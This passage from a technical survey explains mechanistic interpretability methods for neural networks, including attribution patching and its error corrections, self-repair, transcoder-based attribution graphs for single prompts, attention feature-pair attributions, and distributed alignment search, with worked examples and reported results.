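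When nonlinearities are active, Wᵢⱼ is no longer a fixed set of weights. In the exclusive-or network, each input affects y with weight 1 in one activation region and −1 in the next. If we summarise the inputs as Y₁ = x₁ + x₂, the condition requires m = 1 in one region and m = −1 in the other, so no linear summary works in both. In a transformer, the attention weights and the normalisation change with every input, so the effective weights do too.

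An exact summary may still exist, but its equations need not be linear. The output of the exclusive-or network depends on the inputs only through their sum Y₁, so y = ReLU(Y₁) − 2·ReLU(Y₁ − 1) is exact for all inputs. For y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), no equation in the sum alone is exact, even a nonlinear one, because the inputs (0, 0) and (2, −2) have the same sum but give y = 0 and y = 2.

The theory applies to a ReLU network if we consider only interventions that stay within one activation region, where the weights are constant. Around x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, the summary y = Y₁ is exact as long as the sum stays between 0 and 1. Massidda and colleagues require much more, because their interventions may set a variable to any value. In a real network, we would have to prove that each intervention of interest stays in the region, and patching in an activation from a different input may leave it.

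## Estimating internal effects with gradients

Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching from the network's gradient at a single input. It amounts to a linear causal model of everything downstream of the patched activation.

### How attribution patching works

Let a be the activation of one component, such as an attention head, on a clean prompt, and let a + d be its activation on a corrupted prompt. Let M be a score that depends on the output, for example the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". The true effect of the patch is

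M(a + d) − M(a).

Attribution patching replaces this with

∇M(a) · d,

where the gradient ∇M(a) contains the slope of M with respect to each entry of the activation.

The method needs three passes through the network. Two forward passes record all activations on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and the difference between them gives d for every component. A backward pass from M through the clean run then gives the gradients for all components at once. This pass applies the path rule to the network's local slopes, so the estimate is the exact total effect in a linear SCM with the network's graph and the clean-prompt slopes as its weights.

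Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At a thousand runs per second, patching each activation would take a month for this one prompt, and most studies average over many prompts.

### What the estimate leaves out

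A Taylor expansion shows the error:

M(a + d) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · d + ½ dᵀHd + Φ(d).

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of M and describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Φ(d) is the remainder. If H changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance between a and a + d, the remainder is at most L₃‖d‖³/6. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimated L₃ from three points along each patch and found that the resulting bound held in 82 percent of cases in GPT-2 and 95 percent in Gemma-2-2B. This estimated bound can fail because three points can miss the place where H changes fastest.

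For example, let the activation have two entries and let M = a₁a₂. At (1, 1), a patch of d = (1, 1) raises M from 1 to 4, so the true effect is 3. The gradient is (1, 1), so the estimate is 2, and the error of 1 comes from the omitted quadratic term. If we double the patch, the estimate doubles to 4, but the true effect rises to 8, so the error quadruples to 4.

In a linear SCM, effects are proportional to the change and do not depend on context, so H is zero. If the quadratic term is nonzero, the effect per unit of change depends on the size of the patch. This effect also depends on how the rest of the network processes the patched activation on this prompt, because H reflects every computation between the activation and M.

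The properties of a patched component are almost useless for predicting how wrong its estimate is. A neuron applies a known function f to its input z, so a local correction, based only on the neuron, would be ½f″(z)d². Zhang and Wang compared this local curvature with the curvature of the whole network in three model families. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using local curvature as a correction produced errors above 750 percent, much worse than no correction.

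### How large the errors are

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used attribution patching to score edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. In a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions, the estimates and the true effects had an R² of only 0.27. Because the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, they conclude that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are.

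The low slope mostly reflects scatter, so it does not show that the estimates are too large. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and in an ordinary least-squares fit the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The slope here is close to the correlation, so the estimates and the true effects must have almost the same spread. The evidence of overestimation is better for a few outlying edges. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved one of these edges from its clean to its corrupted value, the effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial gradient overestimated the full effect.

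The estimate can also be zero for every component. This happens when a patch's effect is measured by the KL divergence, a common measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the clean run. The divergence is zero without a patch and never negative, so the clean run is a minimum and all slopes there are zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using other measures.

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, which are components with a large effect but a small estimated effect, and found two causes. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is 6 higher than the second's. Softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.998, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score difference is only 0.0025. A patch that changes the difference from 6 to −6 lowers the weight by 0.995, but the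 estimated drop is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. Including the quadratic term adds about 0.18 to the estimate, which is still much smaller than the actual drop.

The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9, its total effect is 0.1. A linear estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, so the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

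Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, has a remedy for each. For saturation, it recomputes the attention weights exactly after each patch and uses the gradient only from there on. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer is on one of two cancelling paths, the estimate still includes the effect of the other. Of the three worst false negatives that this second remedy corrected, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so it must have a different explanation.

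Attribution patching can fail for a whole model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests it on models that control robots from images and written instructions. For one of these models, π0.5, the estimates did not correlate significantly with the true effects (r = 0.089). For changes to direction words, the estimated effect was positive and larger than for any other type of change, but the true effect was negative.

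### Correcting the estimate

Zhang and Wang add the quadratic term to the estimate. One more backward pass gives the product Hd without computing H in full, and the calculation takes about three times as long as plain attribution patching. For large patches, they divide d into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each step, which should shrink the remaining error in proportion to 1/K².

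They tested this on three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In greater-than, it completes a sentence about a war that began in a given year with a later year. In factual recall, it completes a factual statement. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

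| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
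| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works very well for indirect objects in GPT-2 and Llama but barely helps with factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single step doubles the error on indirect objects because the patch is so large that the quadratic term overshoots. The typical head is easier to estimate than the important heads in the table. Across all attention heads in four models, the median error was between 4 and 7 percent before correction and about 1 percent after.

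The results for factual recall are puzzling because integrated gradients, which averages slopes along the path of the patch, should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. In Pythia-410M, ten steps left an error of 63.9 percent. The five-step correction, whose method should also converge to the true effect, left almost the same error. On indirect objects, integrated gradients still had an error of 18.5 percent after 35 steps. The slope may change very sharply along the path, or the estimates and the true effects may measure slightly different things. In either case, the quadratic term is not the main source of error here.

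Head L4H11 in GPT-2 belongs to the circuit that earlier research found for identifying indirect objects. Its true effect of 0.765 ranks 7th among 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would leave it out of the explanation. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but recovers only about two fifths of the missing effect.

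Another approach is to measure some effects exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons, took the median error, and added it to the estimates for the rest. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the corrected estimates were worse than the uncorrected ones in eight of nine settings.

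Each head's error also tends to recur across prompts, so averaging over more prompts does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues measured these recurring errors (true effect minus estimate) on calibration prompts and added them to later average estimates. On factual recall, this correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75 to 79 percent in two models. But on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52 percent, probably because they had chosen which heads to measure by the size of their estimated effects.

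### Self-repair

Even a perfect estimate of each component's individual effect would not predict the effect of changing several components together. If researchers remove one component of a language model, by setting its output to zero or replacing it with a value from an unrelated prompt, later components often compensate, which is called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure it as the difference between an attention head's direct effect on the score of the correct word and the drop in that score when the head is removed. If the head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

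McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model run on 1,209 factual prompts. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the predicted word's score. Late MLP layers that normally lower this score also lowered it less. When the removed layer was near the middle of the model, these two changes together restored most of the lost score.

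Self-repair is consistent with a linear model. Suppose the output is P + B, where P is normally 1 and B = 0.9 − 0.9P, so that B is normally 0. Setting P to zero lowers the output only from 1 to 0.9, because B rises to 0.9. Setting B alone to zero has no effect. Setting both to zero lowers the output by 1, ten times the sum of the separate effects, even though every equation is linear. Effects in a linear SCM add up when we measure each with the other variable held fixed, but here P's effect includes B's response. A linear graph with an arrow from P to B predicts all three results, whereas a list with one score per component cannot represent that arrow.

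GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects behaves much like this. Three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name, and eight backup heads can do the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name-movers changes the margin between the correct and the competing name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

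Complete removal cannot show whether such backups follow linear equations, because it tests only one size of change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the size. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on its false counterpart, or the reverse. Of the 81 downstream directions they examined, 68 responded with a reliable slope. Lines fitted to the responses at three sizes of change predicted the responses at sizes in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91.

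Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these components oppose the signal all the time, rather than switching on when something breaks, so removing the signal removes the opposition. This is good evidence for linear equations within the natural range of activations, though other smooth curves would fit too. The responses levelled off beyond that range. Within it, two of the main neurons interacted somewhat, since small changes to both at once moved the downstream components by more than the sum of their separate effects.

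Other forms of self-repair are clearly nonlinear. Removing a head usually makes the total activation vector shorter, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this contributes self-repair equal to about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, but they call the figure rough, and Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response on their task. Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Heads that normally suppress copied words compensate by suppressing them less, and by the tenth removal they have almost no suppression left to reduce.

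Gradients computed only on the intact network identify backup heads poorly. Gong and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would score 50 percent. Attribution patching scored 65 percent, and part of AtP\* scored 66.5 percent. The method they propose, which compares each head's effect before and after the name-movers are removed, scored 94.1 percent. A similar comparison using AtP\* estimates from both states scored 93.8 percent. The gradients were therefore accurate enough, but they also had to be computed with the name-movers removed, because a backup head's effect depends on whether the name-movers are working.

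### Ranking components and flagging errors

Many uses of attribution patching need only a ranking. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit means deciding which components matter, and that a few matter so much more than the rest that even a large error in the estimates seldom changes the decision. Syed and colleagues' results support this. Despite the weak correlation, on two of three tasks their estimates recovered known circuits better than an established method based on activation patching.

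Zhang and Wang averaged each head's score over prompts, then measured the agreement between the estimated and true rankings with Kendall's τ. It ranged from 0.35 for indirect objects in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, so the estimates put 68 to 86 percent of all pairs of heads in the right order. Factual recall produced the best ranking even though the error for its top five heads was over 50 percent. The top of the ranking is less reliable on individual prompts. On factual recall, the five heads with the highest estimates included on average 31 percent of the true top five in Pythia-410M, 47 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 46 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

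Researchers can also look for untrustworthy estimates before correcting them. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of the estimate:

R = |dᵀHd| / (2|∇M(a) · d|).

A value near 1 means curvature could cancel the estimate or double it. L4H11 has a value of 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it also flagged 40 percent of all components, and nearly two thirds of those were false alarms. For indirect objects in GPT-2, correcting only the components above a lower threshold of 0.1 gave 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the computation.

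The score depends on derivatives at the clean activation, so it can miss some effects. If a ReLU is inactive on the clean prompt and the patch activates it, both the gradient and the quadratic term are zero. Zhang and Wang flag every estimate of zero, but the one-step correction adds nothing in this case. Exact patching avoids this problem, and Kramár and colleagues recommend it for the components with the highest estimates. To look for large effects among the other components, they patch random groups and calculate the probability that they have missed one. This test could still miss a dormant backup, which may have no effect until another component fails.

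## Linear graphs built for a single prompt

Attribution patching approximates a network as linear around one prompt, which introduces error. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead build a second model of the computation whose direct internal effects are linear on that prompt. They map these effects in an attribution graph. Adding up direct effects in this graph involves no approximation, but the second model may work differently from the original.

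### Three steps to a linear model

In a transformer, each position in the text has a running total of activations, called the residual stream, to which every attention layer and MLP layer adds its output. The first step replaces the MLP layers. Their neurons often respond to many unrelated concepts, so Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the MLP outputs from millions of features that are mostly inactive. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as the word "digital". A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

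aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)
ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ.

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ contains the feature activations, ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output, and the matrices E and D contain learned weights. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets all others to zero. Training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a normalised error of 11.5 percent. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and a normalised error of 21.7 percent.

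In the second step, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt, record every attention weight and every number that normalisation divides by, and freeze these values. Attention layers then take averages with fixed weights, and normalisation divides by fixed numbers, so both are linear.

The third step adds error nodes. For each layer and position, it subtracts the transcoder's prediction from the true MLP output and adds the difference back as a constant. Every residual stream activation and output score then matches the original model's exactly on this prompt.

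The nodes of the graph are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t),

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is called a virtual weight. To get the virtual weight, we apply the path rule to all paths from s to t that run through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. The input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming arrows.

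For example, suppose a "digital" feature has an activation of 4 and a single attention head carries it to the last position. If the head gives the word an attention weight of 0.25 and its other weights double the signal, the virtual weight is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the arrow's weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the target feature also receives 1 from another word and 0.3 from an error node, its total input is 2 + 1 + 0.3 = 3.3.

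The threshold inside each feature is the only nonlinearity left. If the threshold in the example is 3, the target is active at an input of 3.3. Halving the source lowers the input to 2.3, so the target's activation falls to 0 rather than 2.3. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that freezes the threshold nonlinearity too. In either version, the graph is a linear SCM as long as the same features stay active, much like a ReLU network within one activation region.

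### An acronym and a sum

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". A full graph can have millions of arrows, so they kept only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. This typically removes 90 percent of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. They then grouped similar features by hand.

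Three main paths remained, starting from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each activates features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and these activate features for writing "DAG". Other features detect that the text is in the middle of an acronym that already has its N. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, an effect the graph leaves out.

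The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features in the original model to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing a word's features this way weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA", as the graph predicts.

Arithmetic allows a more precise test. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separates these paths, but it does not fully explain what happens within them.

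These tests were fairly lenient. For each group in the acronym example, the experimenters chose the range of layers where the intervention most affected the output. They often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, and suppressing the features for "A" in the second position had a clear effect only at minus five times their normal value. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

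### How closely the graph matches the model

Without frozen attention and error nodes, the replacement model for the 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The choice of prompts probably matters a lot. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched it on 98.7 percent of tokens, but the prompts came from the tasks under study. Errors can also affect some aspects of an output more than others. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders, and the images kept their overall composition but differed in fine details.

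Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes, which have no incoming arrows and no interpretation. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or words, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to words. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37.

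The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 80 percent of every node's input comes from features or words, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the influence along a two-step path avoids the error nodes. Cross-layer features raise the score by shortening paths. However, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a much smaller advantage on average over 100 prompts. Its best cross-layer transcoder scored 0.902 and 0.617, while the per-layer version scored 0.894 and 0.577.

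Neither score measures the effects of interventions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore classifies even the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, and argues that changes to the replacement should have the same effects as changes to the original.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this in two ways. On 20 prompts, they set each feature in the graph to zero and measured how much later features changed in the original model. These changes had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicts. This is encouraging, but the comparison ignores signs, so it would not reveal cases where the graph predicts an increase and the feature actually decreases. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from fixed weights and is almost bound to match the prediction.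 Only the effects that pass through other features really test the graph.

The other test changed an activation in both the original model and the error-corrected replacement and compared the resulting changes layer by layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. At that similarity, even the best rescaling of one change leaves 36 percent of the other's squared length unexplained. The match got worse with every further layer, and the changes diverged more in size than in direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the cause is frozen normalisation, which can no longer shrink a growing activation vector.

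Both tests used frozen attention in the original model as well as in the replacement. The figures therefore exclude the error from freezing attention, and the replacement could match the unmodified model less closely.

### The same outputs by a different route

The error nodes guarantee that the replacement model matches the original exactly on the prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two share a mechanism. Even a transcoder with no active features would match exactly, because the error nodes would then contain the entire MLP outputs. As with a Taylor approximation, two models can agree at one point and respond differently to any change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that a single-prompt graph explains the replacement first, and the original only if the replacement is faithful to it.

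Better reconstruction does not solve this problem. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately. Normally they learned the correct features, one for positive and one for negative values of each input. Olah then changed the training data so that 5 percent of it consisted of copies of a single point, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that detects this point and outputs it whole, which takes one active feature instead of three. On this point, the transcoder's first output depends on the second and third inputs, while the original layer's first output depends only on the first input.

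A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out a step of the network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network's first layer computes the parts of the two exclusive-ors (XORs), and its second layer combines them. With a strong enough penalty on active features, the transcoder reproduced all outputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table from the inputs directly to the final answer.

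If both exclusive-ors are true and we intervene to set the first layer's results to zero, the real network's answer changes to false. The transcoder's graph predicts no change, because it has no arrow from those results to the answer. The training objective favours this shortcut because it adds only a small penalty when an active feature writes to additional layers, but a much larger one when another feature activates.

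According to a longer account of the same experiments, real language models show signs of this too. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the output came from features in the first two layers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits of these models.

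Olah proposes penalising differences between the slopes of the transcoder and those of the original layer, which removed the memorised feature in the absolute-value example. This is sensible for causal purposes, because slopes describe how a layer responds to small changes and outputs alone do not. But Olah calls the work very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match of slopes to be desirable in real models, where each neuron helps represent several features.

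### What frozen attention hides

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has strong arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to "Sally" rather than another word. It probably did so because "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time, but the graph treats the attention weights that depend on this as constants.

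The same happens when the model is asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

As a causal model, the graph is missing every arrow into an attention weight. If we replaced 1945 with 1944, the model might attend to a different option, but the frozen graph would still contain the arrow from B at its old strength. The missing arrows matter most for questions about changes to the prompt, since rewording it can redirect attention.

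### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Before softmax, the score that an attention head gives to an earlier position is a product of two parts. One part, the query, comes from the position that is looking for information, and the other, the key, comes from the position that may supply it. If we write both as sums of features and multiply out, we get

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ mᵢⱼ + remaining terms,

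where qᵢ and kⱼ are the activations of features at the two positions and mᵢⱼ is a fixed weight for the pair. The remaining terms involve biases and reconstruction errors. An attribution therefore belongs to a pair of features, and the number of pairs grows quadratically. With 100 active features at each position, every head has 10,000 pairs to consider for just those two positions.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used this formula on GPT-2. In a text where "WebM" appeared twice, they found that a "Web" feature at the second occurrence paired with a "previous token was Web" feature at the first "M". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the same idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku and recorded how much each attention head contributes to each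 arrow of the graph.

Kamath and colleagues found that the model repeats "Aunt Sally" in two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the title before the name and copy the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle and copy it. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the attention score calculation in 3 to 10 percent of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they also froze the attention of all other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, which suggests self-repair.

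In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry "B" to the answer respond to "correct answer" features near 1945, especially when the context calls for a choice between options. Moving these features from B to another option gave causal evidence for this account. However, Kamath and colleagues could not trace in detail how the model recognises the correct answer, because of error nodes.

Another example shows why pairs are necessary. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raises the scores of one group of heads and lowers those of another, while "banana" and "red" do the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Whether two things match depends on their interaction, as in exclusive-or, so separate contributions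 from "banana" and "yellow" cannot represent it.

With this repair, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer and draw arrows only between neighbouring layers. To do this, they replace the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which describe the residual stream without modelling the MLPs. The arrows for effects through the MLPs may therefore hold only very close to the prompt.

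Pair attributions also explain the scores but not the final attention weights, which depend on the differences between the positions' scores. Suppose two positions have scores of 6 and 5, and one pair of features contributes 5 to each. Softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.73. Removing that pair, the largest contributor, reduces the scores to 1 and 0 but leaves the weight at 0.73. Removing instead the pair that contributes the remaining 1 to the first position's score lowers the weight to 0.5.

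*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) includes this competition in a method called ACC++. For a given head and pair of positions, ACC++ splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and splits each output along the directions that the head compares. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each piece affects the attention weight after softmax. It then removes the highest-ranked pieces one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become arrows in the graph, and the procedure repeats for the components they came from. ACC++ has no error nodes because it needs no transcoder.

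On indirect object identification, ACC++ produced smaller graphs than its predecessor, ACC, which used a linear stand-in for attention. The average number of arrows fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2-2B, from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 and from 354 to 147 in Pythia-160M. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe what each arrow carries and tested the descriptions on other text. The descriptions fitted better than chance for 63 percent of the arrows in GPT-2, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and only 31 percent in Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three models. The removal test concerns individual attention weights, which may not affect the answer, though removing some of the selected pieces did often change performance on the task.

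Other methods replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces a substitute made of many small heads that each write in a single direction and are rarely active. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined these heads with transcoders, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers such graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B, including the pairs of features that influence where each head attends. Covering both kinds of layer means there are more replacements to test for faithfulness.

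### How far one graph applies

Part of an attribution graph carries over to other prompts. The virtual weight between two features is the same on every prompt if it runs only through the residual stream, but any part that runs through attention changes with the attention weights. Even the constant part is hard to use. Ameisen and colleagues found many large virtual weights between features that are never active together, and these weights have no effect on ordinary text.

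The features in one prompt's graph may also be absent from another's. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, so the graphs for these twelve prompts would have no feature for saying "during" in common.

Small changes in wording can also change the circuit. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses different circuits to identify indirect objects depending on the order of the names, so it processes "When Mary and John went to the store" and "When John and Mary went to the store" differently even if the answer is the same. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended on other details of the wording. A single graph for the task would therefore mix several mechanisms.

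An attribution graph describes a model's behaviour on one prompt and small changes to it. Its predictions are exact for the replacement model while the same features stay active. They hold for the original model only if the replacement is faithful and attention and normalisation stay close to their recorded values. Extending the description to every prompt in a set would require a certificate, meaning a proof that these conditions hold across the whole set.

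## Linear directions as causal variables

Causal abstraction can describe how a network handles a whole task instead of a single prompt. Researchers propose a causal model with a few meaningful variables, such as "the first two objects are equal", and look for the part of the network's activations that represents each one. Most search only linear subspaces of the activations.

A network encodes a variable linearly if it stores the value in one direction of a layer's activations, or in a subspace spanned by several directions. This differs from the linearity discussed so far, which means that variables affect one another through weighted sums. Either property can hold without the other. The exclusive-or network has a separate number for each input, which is a linear encoding, but no linear equation describes the effect of that input on the output. Conversely, a network could add two quantities,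 which is a linear relation, while storing both as the digits of a single activation.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the small causal model an algorithm. The algorithm abstracts a network if every intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. Whether this holds depends on which activations we match to which variable.

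Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with another small network that computes "and". Its inputs are 0 or 1, and its hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which gives the correct answer for all four inputs. As with the earlier "and" network, swaps can fail if we match each hidden unit to one input. Patching h₁ from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm predicts "true".

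The match fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden activations back gives the coordinates y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. Patching y₁ instead of h₁ gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true", and every other swap works too. The network does implement the algorithm, but the algorithm's variables do not correspond to single neurons.

An alignment map generalises this rotation. It is an invertible function φ that turns a layer's activations h into new coordinates z = φ(h), with one block of coordinates for each variable and another for everything else. To swap a variable, we compute z for a base input and a source input, copy the variable's block from the source to the base, apply φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network on the result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the linear version as activation patching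 in a transformed basis.

The IIA then measures how often the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts after a swap. On a yes-or-no task, chance is about 0.5. The method starts from a guess about the algorithm, an approach that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues find the rotation automatically with a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). Their main test is a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs, as in (A, A, B, B), or within neither, as in (A, B, C, D), and "false" if they match within only one, as in (A, B, C, C). The proposed algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (V₁) and whether the second pair matches (V₂), then checks whether V₁ and V₂ agree.

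They trained a three-layer ReLU network until it solved the task perfectly, then froze its weights. They chose a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable. They then drew pairs of base and source inputs and used the algorithm to work out the correct answer when a variable in the base takes its value from the source. For example, V₁ is true for the base (A, A, B, B) and false for the source (C, D, E, E), so swapping V₁ should change the answer from "true" to "false". They made the same swap in the network by rotating both sets of activations, copying the dimensions for V₁ from the source into the base, and rotating back. Gradient descent adjusted the rotation to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

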